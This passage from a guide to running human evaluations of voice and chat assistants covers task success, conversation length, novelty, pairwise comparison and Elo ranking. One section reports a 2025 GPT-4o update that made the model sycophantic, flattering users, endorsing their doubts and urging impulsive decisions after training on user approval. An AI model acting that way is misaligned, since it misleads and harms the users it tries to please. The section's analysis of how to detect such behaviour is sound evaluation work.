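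A team can limit the problem by publishing the number of exclusions for each assistant and the reasons for them. It can also calculate the lowest and highest success rates possible with the excluded conversations counted. The first assistant's rate would be 27 out of 40, or 67.5%, if all ten excluded conversations had been failures, and 37 out of 40, or 92.5%, if all ten had been successes. The exclusions don't matter much if the ranking stays the same at both extremes, but if it changes, someone should listen to the excluded calls.

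### Misjudging how much an assistant helped

Even people who can see that a task is finished may misjudge how much the assistant helped, because they don't know how the task would have gone without it. The best evidence comes from programming, where researchers can time the work.

Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to solve coding problems. The programmers worked alone, with a model that completed their code as they typed, or with a chat assistant. Those without AI took about 400 seconds per task. On average, programmers using CodeLlama-34b took 64 seconds less than that, while those using the smaller CodeLlama-7b took 10 seconds more. Yet programmers rated the larger model 3.3 out of 10 for helpfulness and the smaller one 4.2. They also accepted 5% of the larger model's code suggestions, compared with 9% of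 the smaller one's.

Their comments suggest why. Many complained that the larger model's suggestions ignored the code they had already written. In chat, it also took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the others. With only 25 to 35 people in most groups, several of these differences could be due to chance. Ratings sometimes matched performance. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 had the highest ratings in chat, and GPT models also saved time. A clearer mismatch is that programmers rated chat assistants much more helpful than code completion, although they performed about equally well with both.

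A larger error appeared in a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 experienced developers who worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

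The developers estimated task times reasonably well in general, with forecasts that correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI. Some said that working with it took less effort, so they may have mistaken less effort for less time. Reduced effort would be a real benefit, but a question about speed doesn't measure it.

The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025 and has probably reversed since. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because the people and tasks with the most to gain were often missing. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and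 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it.

People's answers also depend on what they are asked to estimate. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and the value of the work. The median estimate was a threefold gain in speed, while the medians for three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. In a conversation study, participants asked whether an assistant was "effective" have to decide for themselves whether to judge speed, effort or results.

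### When users prefer a worse assistant

People can also like an assistant for behaviour that is bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automatic evaluations generally looked good, and that a trial with a small share of users suggested people liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the update, then began withdrawing it within days.

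OpenAI had also added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which it believes helped weaken the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. A trial that measured whether users liked the replies was unlikely to expose the problem, because training had partly rewarded the model for replies that users liked. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

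A rating at the end of a ten-minute conversation is short-term feedback. A participant who has just been told that their business plan is brilliant may well rate the assistant highly, even if the plan is flawed. To detect this, a study needs scenarios in which the right reply is unwelcome, such as a plan with an obvious flaw, and third-party raters who check whether the assistant pointed out the flaw.

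### Why perceived quality still matters

Satisfaction ratings are still useful because they reflect more than task success. A caller who gets the right appointment after repeating her date of birth four times may call a different clinic next time. In open chat, there is often no outcome to check, and whether the participant enjoyed the conversation may be the main thing worth knowing.

Early researchers on spoken dialogue built this view into their methods. *PARADISE*, a framework from 1997, treats user satisfaction as the outcome to explain, and success as one of its causes. It scores a system as follows:

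performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

κ measures task success, corrected for chance agreement, and each cᵢ is a cost such as elapsed time. N puts the measures on a common scale, and regressing users' satisfaction ratings on them gives the weights α and wᵢ. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* applied the method to TOOT, a train-timetable system. Accurate speech recognition contributed most to satisfaction, followed by task success and shorter dialogues.

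Researchers disagree about how closely success and satisfaction are related in general. Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, combined raw data from 73 studies of software and found generally low correlations. *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009) puts the average of those correlations at about 0.2, but its analysis found evidence that a general quality of usability underlies both objective and subjective measures. The two kinds of measure still form separate factors in that analysis, so a team that collects only one loses information.

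It costs little to collect all three. After a tool-calling task without a visible tracker, participants can answer "Did the assistant do what you asked?" with yes, no or not sure, and then rate their satisfaction. Software checks the outcome. An invented result for 100 conversations, leaving out the "not sure" answers for simplicity, might look like this:

| | Participant believes it was done | Participant believes it was not done |
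|---|---|---|
| Task done | 60 | 5 |
| Task not done | 15 | 20 |

The success rate is 65%, but participants would report 75%. They missed 15 of the 35 failures, or 43%. These unnoticed failures deserve the most attention, because a caller who doesn't know that the booking failed won't try again and will turn up at the clinic without an appointment.

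## How long each conversation should last

A participant can only judge what happens before the conversation ends. An assistant that loses track of a caller's request after eight minutes will seem fine in a three-minute conversation, while one that needs four minutes to book an appointment will seem to have failed. But longer conversations cost more, so a team with a fixed budget has to choose between longer conversations and more participants.

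### From one exchange to ten minutes

The shortest design is a single exchange, in which the participant makes one request and judges the reply. Li and colleagues used it to collect their 7,500 votes from 484 people. They paid $2.50 for ten votes and at least $15 an hour, which allows about a minute per vote. In the voice study, $2.50 paid for one ten-minute conversation, so single exchanges cover many more requests for the same money. They also suit simple questions. About half of a sample of 100 requests in the study asked for some kind of knowledge, and one reply is often enough for such a request.

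A single reply doesn't show whether an assistant can correct a misunderstanding or remember what the user said earlier. Rating single replies may also favour long answers, because the participant can't ask for more. Participants in the study by Li and colleagues generally preferred the more detailed reply, whereas participants in the ten-minute conversations often complained about long-winded answers. The format may explain some of this difference, since people can skim a long written answer but not a spoken one.

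Hume, which develops voice models, used conversations of one to three minutes to compare its EVI 3 with GPT-4o. Cowen reports in *Introducing EVI 3* that participants didn't know which model they were talking to and were told only to "get the AI to say something interesting." They rated amusement, audio quality, empathy, expressiveness, interruption handling, naturalness and response speed, and EVI 3 did better on all seven.

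People can judge most of these qualities within a minute or two, so the short length suits the questions. But none of the seven covers accuracy or usefulness, so an assistant could do well on all of them while giving bad advice. The announcement also omits the number of participants, so readers can't tell how much of EVI 3's lead could be due to chance.

After a pilot, Gan and colleagues chose a conversation length of ten minutes. Conversations of that length typically had 15 to 25 turns, enough to ask follow-up questions and finish a task. At the same pace, a three-minute conversation would have about five to seven turns, and a one-minute conversation about two.

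| Length | What participants can judge | What they will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| One exchange | Speech recognition, voice, speed, quality of a first answer | Memory, follow-up questions, recovery from mistakes |
| One to three minutes | Also tone, interruptions and simple follow-up questions | Repetition, lost context, longer tasks |
| Ten minutes | Also repetition, lost context and tasks with several steps | Whether they would still like the assistant after a week |

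### Evidence that length changes the result

Voice Showdown collected votes at different points in people's ordinary conversations. After choosing between two spoken replies, users could say that the losing model had misheard them, given a poor answer or sounded worse. Gosai and colleagues found that poor answers accounted for 23% of failures on the first turn and 43% from turn 11 onwards.

These figures don't prove that answers get worse as a conversation goes on. They are shares of all failures, so the content share would also rise if mishearing became less common. Users also decided how long to talk, and those who reached turn 11 may have had harder questions. Even so, if people will use the assistant for long conversations, a study limited to opening exchanges would give too much weight to hearing and too little to content.

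The models' ranking may also change as a conversation gets longer. Most models won less often later on, but the two GPT Realtime models won slightly more often. One model's win is another's loss, so these win rates compare the models with each other and don't measure how good their replies were.

An older study of text chatbots shows that a first exchange can be misleading. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) had participants choose between two models' replies at every turn of a conversation. Each conversation began with the participant saying "Hi!" and lasted six turns per side. When BlenderBot3B was compared with three related models, its win rates tended to be close to 50% for the first turn or two and higher after that.

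BlenderBot3B did very badly on the first turn against a much smaller version of itself, possibly because it was less likely to reply with "Hi" or "Hello". Leaving out that turn raised its share of preference votes from 48% to 52%. Both figures are close enough to 50% to be due to chance, but a study of first replies alone would have favoured the smaller model.

*Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions* (Wu, Mazaré and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in speech. The researchers retrained Moshi, a voice model that can listen and speak at the same time, using examples of poor replies and better alternatives. People then talked with the original and retrained versions for 30 seconds to more than two minutes. Third-party raters scored the transcripts for coherence, engagement and relevance.

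In conversations of about 30 seconds, the retrained version was more engaging, coherent and relevant. At about 90 and 120 seconds it was still more engaging, but the results for coherence and relevance were mixed. A study that used only 30-second conversations would have missed this weakness. Wu and colleagues point out that their training examples mostly dealt with the first poor reply in a conversation, so the model had little training on later replies.

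The evidence is fairly weak, however. The analysis used 99 conversations per model, or about 33 at each length if they were evenly spread. With samples that small, the gap between two averages has a standard error of about a quarter of a standard deviation, so modest changes from one length to the next could be due to chance.

*Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) found less effect on rankings. It tested voice models on set tasks with time limits of 30, 60 and 120 seconds, and the order of the models stayed mostly the same. Scores rose between 30 and 60 seconds, because the models had more time to act, and mostly levelled off after that. Raon kept improving on one task, where its score rose from 0.14 at 30 seconds to 0.29 at 120. These scores measured task results rather than participants' opinions, and even the longest conversations were short compared with those in the voice study.

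### How novelty affects ratings

Even after a ten-minute conversation, participants can rate only their first impression. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied repeated conversations by assigning 2,028 adults in the UK to different versions of the language model Llama 3.1 70B. Some versions were warm and tried to build a relationship with the user, while others were cool and formal. Participants talked with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated each conversation from 0 to 100.

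After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points higher for engagement than the cool ones. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings of the warm versions fell by about 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cool ones rose by 0.19. For helpfulness, the warm and cool versions had almost the same average over the month, and the difference between them didn't change significantly with time. A study with one conversation per person would have exaggerated the lasting appeal of a warm personality but been about right on helpfulness.

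Smaller studies also found that interest fades. In *Connect With Me*, 58 people used a chatbot daily for two weeks. Their average session fell from 18.5 minutes on the first day to 8.5 on the last, mostly within the first three days. According to Tilburg University, Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis had more than a hundred people, mostly students, chat with a bot called Mitsuku every other day for three weeks. Participants enjoyed the conversations less after the first one, as the bot became predictable. Mitsuku relied largely on prewritten replies, so today's assistants may stay interesting for longer.

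Novelty matters less when the assistants are about equally novel, because it raises all their scores by a similar amount. It matters more when one assistant has a striking voice or personality. Longer conversations won't solve this, since the novelty in these studies wore off over days. A team can instead invite a random group of participants back for several sessions with the same assistant, and compare the gaps between the assistants' scores in the first and last sessions. Many people will accept if the sessions are short. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, 89% of participants completed all four weeks.

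### What a score at the end summarises

A participant in the voice study gave one overall score to about 20 turns, and people may not weigh every turn equally. The *recency effect* is the extra weight people give to what happened last, and it is strongest when they judge straight away. According to the related *peak-end rule*, people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its ending.

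Smith and colleagues tested for a recency effect. In another part of their study, participants talked with one chatbot and marked whether each reply was engaging, human-like or interesting. At the end, they rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each turn contributed to the final score:

final score = b₀ + b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + … + b₆r₆

Here r₁ is the average mark for the first reply, b₁ is its weight, and so on. The later turns generally had larger weights.

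This could affect a ranking. Suppose the four quarters of a conversation with assistant A deserve scores of 5, 5, 4 and 3, and those of a conversation with assistant B deserve 3, 4, 5 and 5. Both conversations average 4.25, but if participants weight the quarters 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, A gets 3.9 and B gets 4.6.

*Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) found that a successful suggestion in the final turn affected the overall impression more than earlier turns did. Giving the ending more weight can be reasonable when the final suggestion decides whether the user gets what they wanted. It is less reasonable when a timer ends the conversation, because the timer may cut off an assistant in the middle of a good answer. A warning one minute before the end would let participants finish.

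Researchers can also ask for a rating of every turn. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* argues for this on the grounds that a few turns often determine whether a user is satisfied, and a score for the whole conversation can't identify them. Turn ratings are therefore useful for finding faults, but may be worse for choosing between assistants. Smith and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of the ratings and counted how often BlenderBot3B scored higher than each of the other three models. It did so more often with final scores than with turn ratings, against all three models and on all three questions. Against the weakest model, it scored higher on human-likeness in 73% of samples with final scores and 62% with turn ratings. However, the final scores varied more between batches of participants. Combining the two kinds of rating worked slightly better than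 using final scores alone.

Rating every turn during a spoken conversation would mean about 20 interruptions in ten minutes. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022) avoided interruptions by having participants rate each turn after the conversation ended, and then rate the conversation as a whole. Those participants had exchanged messages with a person playing a search assistant. After a spoken conversation, participants would have to read a transcript or listen again, which could nearly double the time. Reviewing the turns would also remind them of ones they had forgotten, so a team that wants an ordinary overall rating should ask for it first.

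A cheaper option is to ask one question after three minutes and again at the end. The two answers show whether the gap between assistants grows during the conversation. Because people may try to be consistent with their first answer, the team should ask only a random half of the participants the early question.

### Fewer long conversations or more short ones

The pay rates in the voice study can be used to compare different lengths. Leaving out Prolific's fees and the success bonus, a participant who gave feedback received $0.50 plus $0.25 for each minute of conversation. A conversation of m minutes therefore costs:

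cost = $0.50 + $0.25 × m

A ten-minute conversation costs $3.00 and a three-minute one costs $1.25, so $3,000 buys 1,000 long conversations or 2,400 short ones. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of conversations. If individual ratings are equally noisy at both lengths, the standard error with short conversations is smaller by a factor of √(2,400 / 1,000), or about 1.55.

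| Length | Cost per conversation | Conversations for $3,000 | Standard error (ten minutes = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $0.75 | 4,000 | 0.50 |
| 3 minutes | $1.25 | 2,400 | 0.65 |
| 5 minutes | $1.75 | 1,714 | 0.76 |
| 10 minutes | $3.00 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 20 minutes | $5.50 | 545 | 1.35 |

A smaller standard error is only an advantage if the gap between the assistants stays about the same. The longer conversation is the better buy only if it increases the gap, relative to the noise in the ratings, by more than 1.55 times:

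(gap₁₀ / s₁₀) / (gap₃ / s₃) > 1.55

Here gap₁₀ and gap₃ are the true differences between two assistants' average ratings after ten and three minutes, and s₁₀ and s₃ are the standard deviations of individual ratings. If the gap after three minutes is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 1.4 at both lengths, the gap after ten minutes would have to exceed about 0.46. If longer conversations reduced the standard deviation to 1.2, a gap of 0.40 would be enough.

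Longer conversations probably reduce noise somewhat. A misheard sentence can spoil a conversation of six turns but may hardly matter in one of 20. However, much of the variation between ratings comes from how generous participants are and which scenario they get, and longer conversations don't remove that. Suppose random variation between turns adds 2/k to the variance of a rating after k turns. If the standard deviation is 1.40 with 20 turns, it will be 1.48 with six, and the required factor will fall only from 1.55 to 1.46.

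A small pilot can't measure the two gaps precisely enough to apply the rule. With 100 participants per assistant at each length, each gap would have a standard error of about 0.2, too large to distinguish 0.30 from 0.46. The team will usually have to choose a length by judging when the differences it cares about are likely to appear. Three minutes is probably enough to compare two voices for the same assistant. But if one assistant starts repeating itself after six minutes, gap₃ may be zero, and running more three-minute conversations won't reveal the problem.

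For assigned tasks, a pilot is more useful because software can record how long each task takes, and the team can then set a limit that gives nearly everyone time to finish. With a shorter limit, a slow but reliable assistant will look like one that can't do the task. The limit can differ between scenarios, as long as it is the same for every assistant.

### Early endings and pay

Participants in the voice study could earn up to $3.00 before the success bonus, and anyone who left after four minutes gave up $1.50 of that. Paying by the minute is fair to people whose conversations run long, and it discourages rushing. But it also gives a participant who completes the task in four minutes a reason to keep talking for another six. If the recency effect is strong, that filler could affect the rating more than the task did. Flat pay instead gives participants a reason to leave as early as they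 can.

A compromise is to set a minimum, such as three minutes, and pay the full amount to anyone who stays that long. Participants can then stop when they have nothing more to say. Some will leave as soon as they can, so the team should ask why they stopped and plan for shorter conversations on average.

Pay should also cover the time spent outside the conversation. Gan and colleagues put the total time at 10 to 13 minutes, including the consent form and the ratings. A participant who earned $3.00 for 13 minutes was paid $13.85 an hour, below the $15 the researchers intended. If a three-minute conversation also takes three extra minutes, $1.25 is $12.50 an hour. Paying $15 an hour for all of this time would raise the cost to $3.25 for a long conversation and $1.50 for a short one. The same $3,000 would then buy 923 long conversations or 2,000 short ones, and the factor in the rule would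 fall from 1.55 to 1.47.

Early endings are also evidence about the assistant. Chu and colleagues estimated users' overall satisfaction from third-party ratings of individual turns, and their estimates improved when they modelled users' decisions to continue or stop. A team that discards short conversations may discard the unhappiest participants. Suppose 20 out of 100 people give up on an assistant early and rate it 2, while the other 80 give it an average rating of 4.5. The average for all 100 is 4.0, but leaving out the early endings raises it to 4.5. Teams should keep these ratings and report how many people stopped early with each assistant, along with the median conversation length.

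### Fatigue

Long conversations may also tire participants. Gan and colleagues chose ten minutes partly to avoid this, but they give no figures on fatigue from their pilot. Studies with third-party raters sometimes set much shorter limits. *MOSS-TTSD* (2026), which presents a model that turns scripts into spoken dialogue, limited clips to 90 seconds to keep raters focused. This limit was a precaution rather than a finding, and people may stay attentive for longer when they take part in a conversation than when they only listen.

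A team can look for fatigue in its pilot recordings by measuring how much participants say per turn and how long they pause before speaking. If their turns get shorter in the last few minutes with every assistant, the conversation is probably too long. If this happens with only one assistant, participants are more likely to be bored or frustrated with that assistant, and shortening the conversation would hide a real difference.

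## Scoring one assistant at a time or comparing two

Many people find it hard to say whether a conversation deserves a 4 or a 5, but easy to say which of two they liked better. This is the main argument for head-to-head comparisons. The main argument against them is that people normally use one assistant at a time, so a difference that stands out in a comparison may hardly matter in daily use.

### The main designs

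In studies that score one assistant at a time, each participant has one conversation and then scores it, as in the voice study. A separate group scores each assistant, and the researchers compare the groups' average scores. They recruit another group for each assistant they add.

Participants can have a full conversation with each of two assistants, then say which was better. The Speech Agent Arena works this way. A generous or harsh participant judges both assistants by the same standard, which can also reduce the number of people needed. But the first conversation can affect the second. Someone who got a good meal plan from the first assistant may find another one repetitive, or may have learned to ask better questions.

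*Two finished conversations, judged by a third party.* Researchers collect conversations with each assistant, and a rater reads or listens to one from each and chooses between them. The conversations can be reused, so a team that kept its recordings of GPT-4o mini could still compare a new assistant with it after the shutdown. In a cheaper variant called *self-chat*, two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other. No person steers the conversation, so researchers learn little about how the chatbot responds to people.

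In a turn-by-turn comparison, the participant says something, gets a reply from each assistant and picks one. The conversation continues from the chosen reply, so each assistant builds on a history that the other partly wrote. An assistant that tends to wander off the subject may do better than it would alone, because the other assistant's replies keep bringing the conversation back.

Choosing at each turn also requires speakers to take clear turns. Gosai and colleagues say that side-by-side votes can't capture interruptions and overlapping speech, and they plan a different ranking method for models that listen and speak at the same time. Until such a method exists, judging whole conversations is safer for these models.

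### Which design detects which difference

Smith and colleagues compared these methods, except for two full conversations with the same participant. They used text chatbots that are now very old, so the results are useful only as evidence about methods. They tested BlenderBot3B, which has 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), against three close relatives:

- **Length:** the same model without its minimum reply length of 20 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word.
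- **Size:** a version with 90 million parameters.
- **Fine-tuning:** a model of the same size trained only on Reddit posts, without the later training on dialogue.

Participants who chose between replies also explained each choice. Those who talked with only one chatbot marked each reply and gave a final score, as described earlier. The three questions were about preference, humanness and interest.

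The average sample for each pair and question was 231 choices between replies, from about 38 conversations, or 324 choices between finished conversations. For the scores, each chatbot had an average of 411 marks for single replies and 68 final scores. On the preference question, BlenderBot3B's win rates were:

| Method | Length | Size | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two replies | 74% | 49% | 93% |
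| Third-party choice, conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Third-party choice, self-chat | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Marks for each reply | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Final score from 1 to 5 | 58% | 60% | 71% |

Smith and colleagues expected BlenderBot3B to be the best of the four models, so they considered a method more sensitive if it gave BlenderBot3B a higher win rate. By that standard, third-party choices were best at detecting differences in length, final scores at detecting differences in size, and choices between replies at detecting differences in fine-tuning. The same pattern held for the questions about humanness and interest.

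When participants chose the more human of two replies, they picked the fine-tuned BlenderBot3B over the Reddit model 93% of the time. The Reddit model's replies often made little sense in context, and participants noticed this when they saw one beside a better reply. Third-party raters, who compared the models' conversations with people, noticed it less and picked BlenderBot3B as more human only 54% of the time.

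Part of that gap comes from how the researchers counted. The 93% is the share of conversations in which BlenderBot3B won more turns than its rival, not counting the first turn. This majority rule exaggerates a lead. For example, a chatbot with a 67% chance of winning each of five independent turns will win the majority about 80% of the time. Counting every turn equally reduces the humanness figure from 93% to 84%, which is still far above 54%.

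The size result is much weaker. A win rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 68 final scores per chatbot and about 8 with 38 conversations, so the difference between 60% and 49% could be due to chance.

The length result is statistically clear but harder to interpret. Smith and colleagues suggest that seeing both chatbots' replies makes the difference in length more obvious, which would explain why the final scores, from people who saw only one chatbot at a time, favoured the longer replies less. The comparison is the better measure of which replies people would choose when offered both. For estimating how much happier a team's users would be with longer replies, the scores may be more accurate, and the comparison may exaggerate the benefit.

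The number of chatbots also affects the choice of design. Collecting both kinds of score on all three questions took 4.39 hours of paid work per chatbot, or less than 18 hours for all four. Each pairwise method took about 6 hours for one pair and one question. At that rate, comparing all six pairs on all three questions would take more than 100 hours. A team could save time by asking several questions at once or leaving out some pairs.

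Scores, however, depended so heavily on the day of collection that Smith and colleagues collected them for all four chatbots at the same time.

### How noisy single scores are

Individual scores can be very noisy. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (Liang, Zou and Yu, 2020) studied 3,608 conversations about films between Amazon customers and Gunrock, a voice chatbot that won Amazon's Alexa Prize in 2018. At the end of each conversation, customers rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to talk to it again. They gave a 5 in 44% of the conversations. An expert reviewed 50 of those and gave 27 of them a 4 or less.

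Two researchers then compared about 400 pairs of conversations and judged which one would make a user more likely to return. They agreed well with each other but disagreed with the customers' ratings on about a third of the pairs. The rate depended on how far apart the two ratings were:

| Difference between the two customers' ratings | Pairs on which the researchers disagreed |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 45% |
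| 2 points | 38% |
| 3 points | 22% |
| 4 points | 16% |

When ratings differed by one point, they predicted the researchers' choice little better than chance. Some of this disagreement reflects customers' different standards, since one customer's 4 may mean the same as another's 5. The researchers also hadn't taken part in the conversations, so they may have missed things the customers enjoyed or disliked.

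These results suggest that one person's score is not a reliable way to find bad conversations. They matter less for comparing assistants. All the conversations were with the same chatbot, whereas a study of two assistants compares their average scores, and averaging cancels out much of the noise. Liang and colleagues accept that many noisy ratings can show which system is better.

In internal studies by Amazon's Alexa team, users reportedly gave several conversations the same score but could still clearly rank them. A direct comparison would have picked up those differences. These users were unpaid and untrained, so participants with detailed instructions, like those in the voice study, may score more carefully.

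### OpenAI's test of GPT-Live

When OpenAI launched GPT-Live-1 in ChatGPT in July 2026, it used head-to-head comparisons with the earlier Advanced Voice Mode, which waited for silence before replying. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes "matched 5–10 minute conversations" in which people judged overall preference, turn-taking, interruptions, conversational flow and naturalness. People preferred GPT-Live-1 to the older mode 75.7% of the time and preferred the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini to the older mode 69.2% of the time, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time*.

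The length of the conversations suits the questions, because awkward pauses and interruptions show up within ten minutes. But the text of the announcement leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge the result. It doesn't say how many people took part, how OpenAI recruited them, what "matched" means, or whether people had the conversations themselves or listened to recordings. It also doesn't give the order of the conversations or the margin of error, or say whether OpenAI hid the model names and how it handled ties. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers only safety tests, and the September announcement for developers reports automatic benchmarks.

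The missing sample size matters because, if 100 people took part, the 95% Wilson interval for 75.7% would run from about 66% to 83%. The win over the old mode would still be clear, but the difference between GPT-Live-1 and the mini version could easily be chance.

Blinding would also have been difficult, because GPT-Live-1 can say "mhmm" while a person is still talking and the old mode couldn't. Anyone who had used ChatGPT's voice mode might have guessed which was new. OpenAI had also remastered the voices for GPT-Live, so some of the preference may have been for how the new voices sounded.

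Finally, the result doesn't show how the model compares with competitors. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, in *The Batch*, points out that OpenAI published comparisons only with the model's predecessor.

The voice study gives some idea of how large a 75.7% preference is. If opinions of two assistants follow bell curves and are unrelated, the chance that a random opinion of A is higher than a random opinion of B is:

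share preferring A = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(s²ₐ + s²ᵦ))

Here sₐ and sᵦ are the standard deviations of the two sets of ratings. GPT-4o-audio-preview averaged 4.98 and GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview 3.69, with standard deviations of about 0.97 and 1.53. The formula gives 76% for this pair, so OpenAI's result corresponds to roughly the gap between the best and the second-worst assistant in that study. The gap of 0.32 between GPT-4o-audio-preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash corresponds to only 58%. These figures are rough, because people who try both assistants may notice differences that people who try only one would miss.

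### Keeping a comparison fair

People may favour the assistant they hear first, recognise a brand, or dislike a voice. Randomly assigning participants doesn't prevent these problems, because they arise within each comparison.

The order in which participants try two assistants can bias the comparison. Suppose the assistants are equally good, but 55% of people choose whichever they try first. If assistant A always comes first, it will appear to win with 55% of the vote. If each assistant comes first for a random half of participants, the shares will average 50%, because both assistants get the same benefit, even though individuals still favour the first one they try. Reporting the results separately for each order shows how strong the effect was.

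Voice Showdown always plays reply A first and estimates from the votes how much this helps A. The estimate is 0.05 on the scale of its ranking formula, so the first of two equally good replies would win about 51.2% of the time. This advantage is small, but people are comparing single replies. It could be larger after two ten-minute conversations, when people may be tired or may remember the second one better.

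Users who know a model's voice can recognise it even when its name is hidden. In Voice Showdown, one of the two replies comes from the model the user is already talking with, so the platform gives that model a different voice for the comparison. Gosai and colleagues found almost no advantage for the current model, which suggests that the method works. But people may also have favoured the familiar way of talking and disliked the unfamiliar voice, so that the two effects cancelled out.

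**Voice.** Voice Showdown also pairs only voices of the same gender, because people's preferences about gender could affect the vote. A team comparing language models can go further and use the same speech synthesiser for both. This isn't possible for models that produce speech directly, and it would be a mistake if the team also wants to compare voices.

The platform holds back the faster reply until the other is ready. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that, in the text version of the project, people tended to prefer replies that took longer to load. It suggests that they may have taken the wait as a sign of careful thought, but doesn't rule out other causes.

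Giving both assistants the same response delay makes sense when a team is choosing a model to build its own software around. If the team is choosing between finished products, each should keep its own delay, because customers will have to wait that long.

Participants also have to listen to both replies. Voice Showdown requires at least three seconds of each before a vote. People can judge a voice in that time but usually not an answer, so some votes may depend on little more than the first few words.

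### From votes to a ranking

A study of two assistants can simply report the share of people who preferred each. With more assistants, some may face stronger opponents than others, so their win rates aren't directly comparable. The *Bradley-Terry model* deals with this by giving each assistant a strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, the probability that A wins is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

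Two assistants of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. A computer finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Only differences between strengths matter, so the analyst has to fix one assistant's strength at an arbitrary value.

The formula also works in reverse:

a − b = ln(P / (1 − P))

The model can rank pairs of assistants that nobody has tested against each other. For GPT-Live-1 against the old voice mode, P is 0.757 and the difference in strength is ln(0.757 / 0.243), or 1.136. For the mini version against the old voice mode, the difference is ln(0.692 / 0.308), or 0.809. The difference between the two new assistants is therefore 0.327, and the model predicts that GPT-Live-1 would win 58% of direct comparisons with the mini version.

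Many leaderboards use *Elo* ratings, a scale that comes from chess. The formula is the same apart from the units:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rᵦ − Rₐ) / 400))

Rₐ and Rᵦ are the two ratings. To convert a difference in strength into Elo points, multiply it by 400 / ln(10), or about 173.7. GPT-Live-1's lead of 1.136 is then about 197 points. Other gaps convert as follows:

| Elo gap | Predicted share for the stronger assistant |
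|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A gap of 50 points may look large on a leaderboard, but the weaker assistant would still win more than two comparisons in five.

The model predicts every pairing from one number per assistant, and those predictions can be wrong. In Voice Showdown's spoken ranking of March 2026, GPT Realtime had 962 points and GPT Realtime 1.5 had 920. On the usual Elo scale, that gap predicts that GPT Realtime would win 56% of their direct comparisons. Gosai and colleagues report that it won about three-quarters. There may have been few such comparisons, or GPT Realtime 1.5's trouble with short and non-English speech may have hurt it more against this opponent than against others. A team choosing between two particular assistants should look at their direct comparisons as well as their ratings.

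Studies that compare two assistants also need a rule for counting ties. Suppose 100 people compare two assistants, and 30 prefer A, 10 prefer B and 60 have no preference. Leaving out the ties gives A 75% of the vote. Counting each tie as half a win for each assistant, as Voice Showdown does, gives A 60%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one can't tell how many people had no preference.

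### Correcting for length and formatting

People often prefer longer replies. In the text version of Showdown, a reply that was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Scale AI corrects for this by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γd))

Here d is how much longer A's reply is than B's, and γ is the effect of length, estimated from all the votes. If longer replies tend to win whichever model wrote them, γ is positive, and a model gets less credit for winning with a longer reply. Another term adjusts for formatting, such as headings and bullet points, in the same way.

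Formatting had a weight of 0.31 in the part of Voice Showdown where people speak and read the replies. Its weight was only 0.07 when they heard the replies, though they could still see a transcript. The correction changed the spoken ranking considerably:

| Model | Elo before correction | Elo after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio | 1060 | 1075 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 1059 | 1102 |
| Grok Voice | 1024 | 1093 |
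| Qwen 3 Omni | 1000 | 1000 |
| GPT Realtime | 962 | 1015 |
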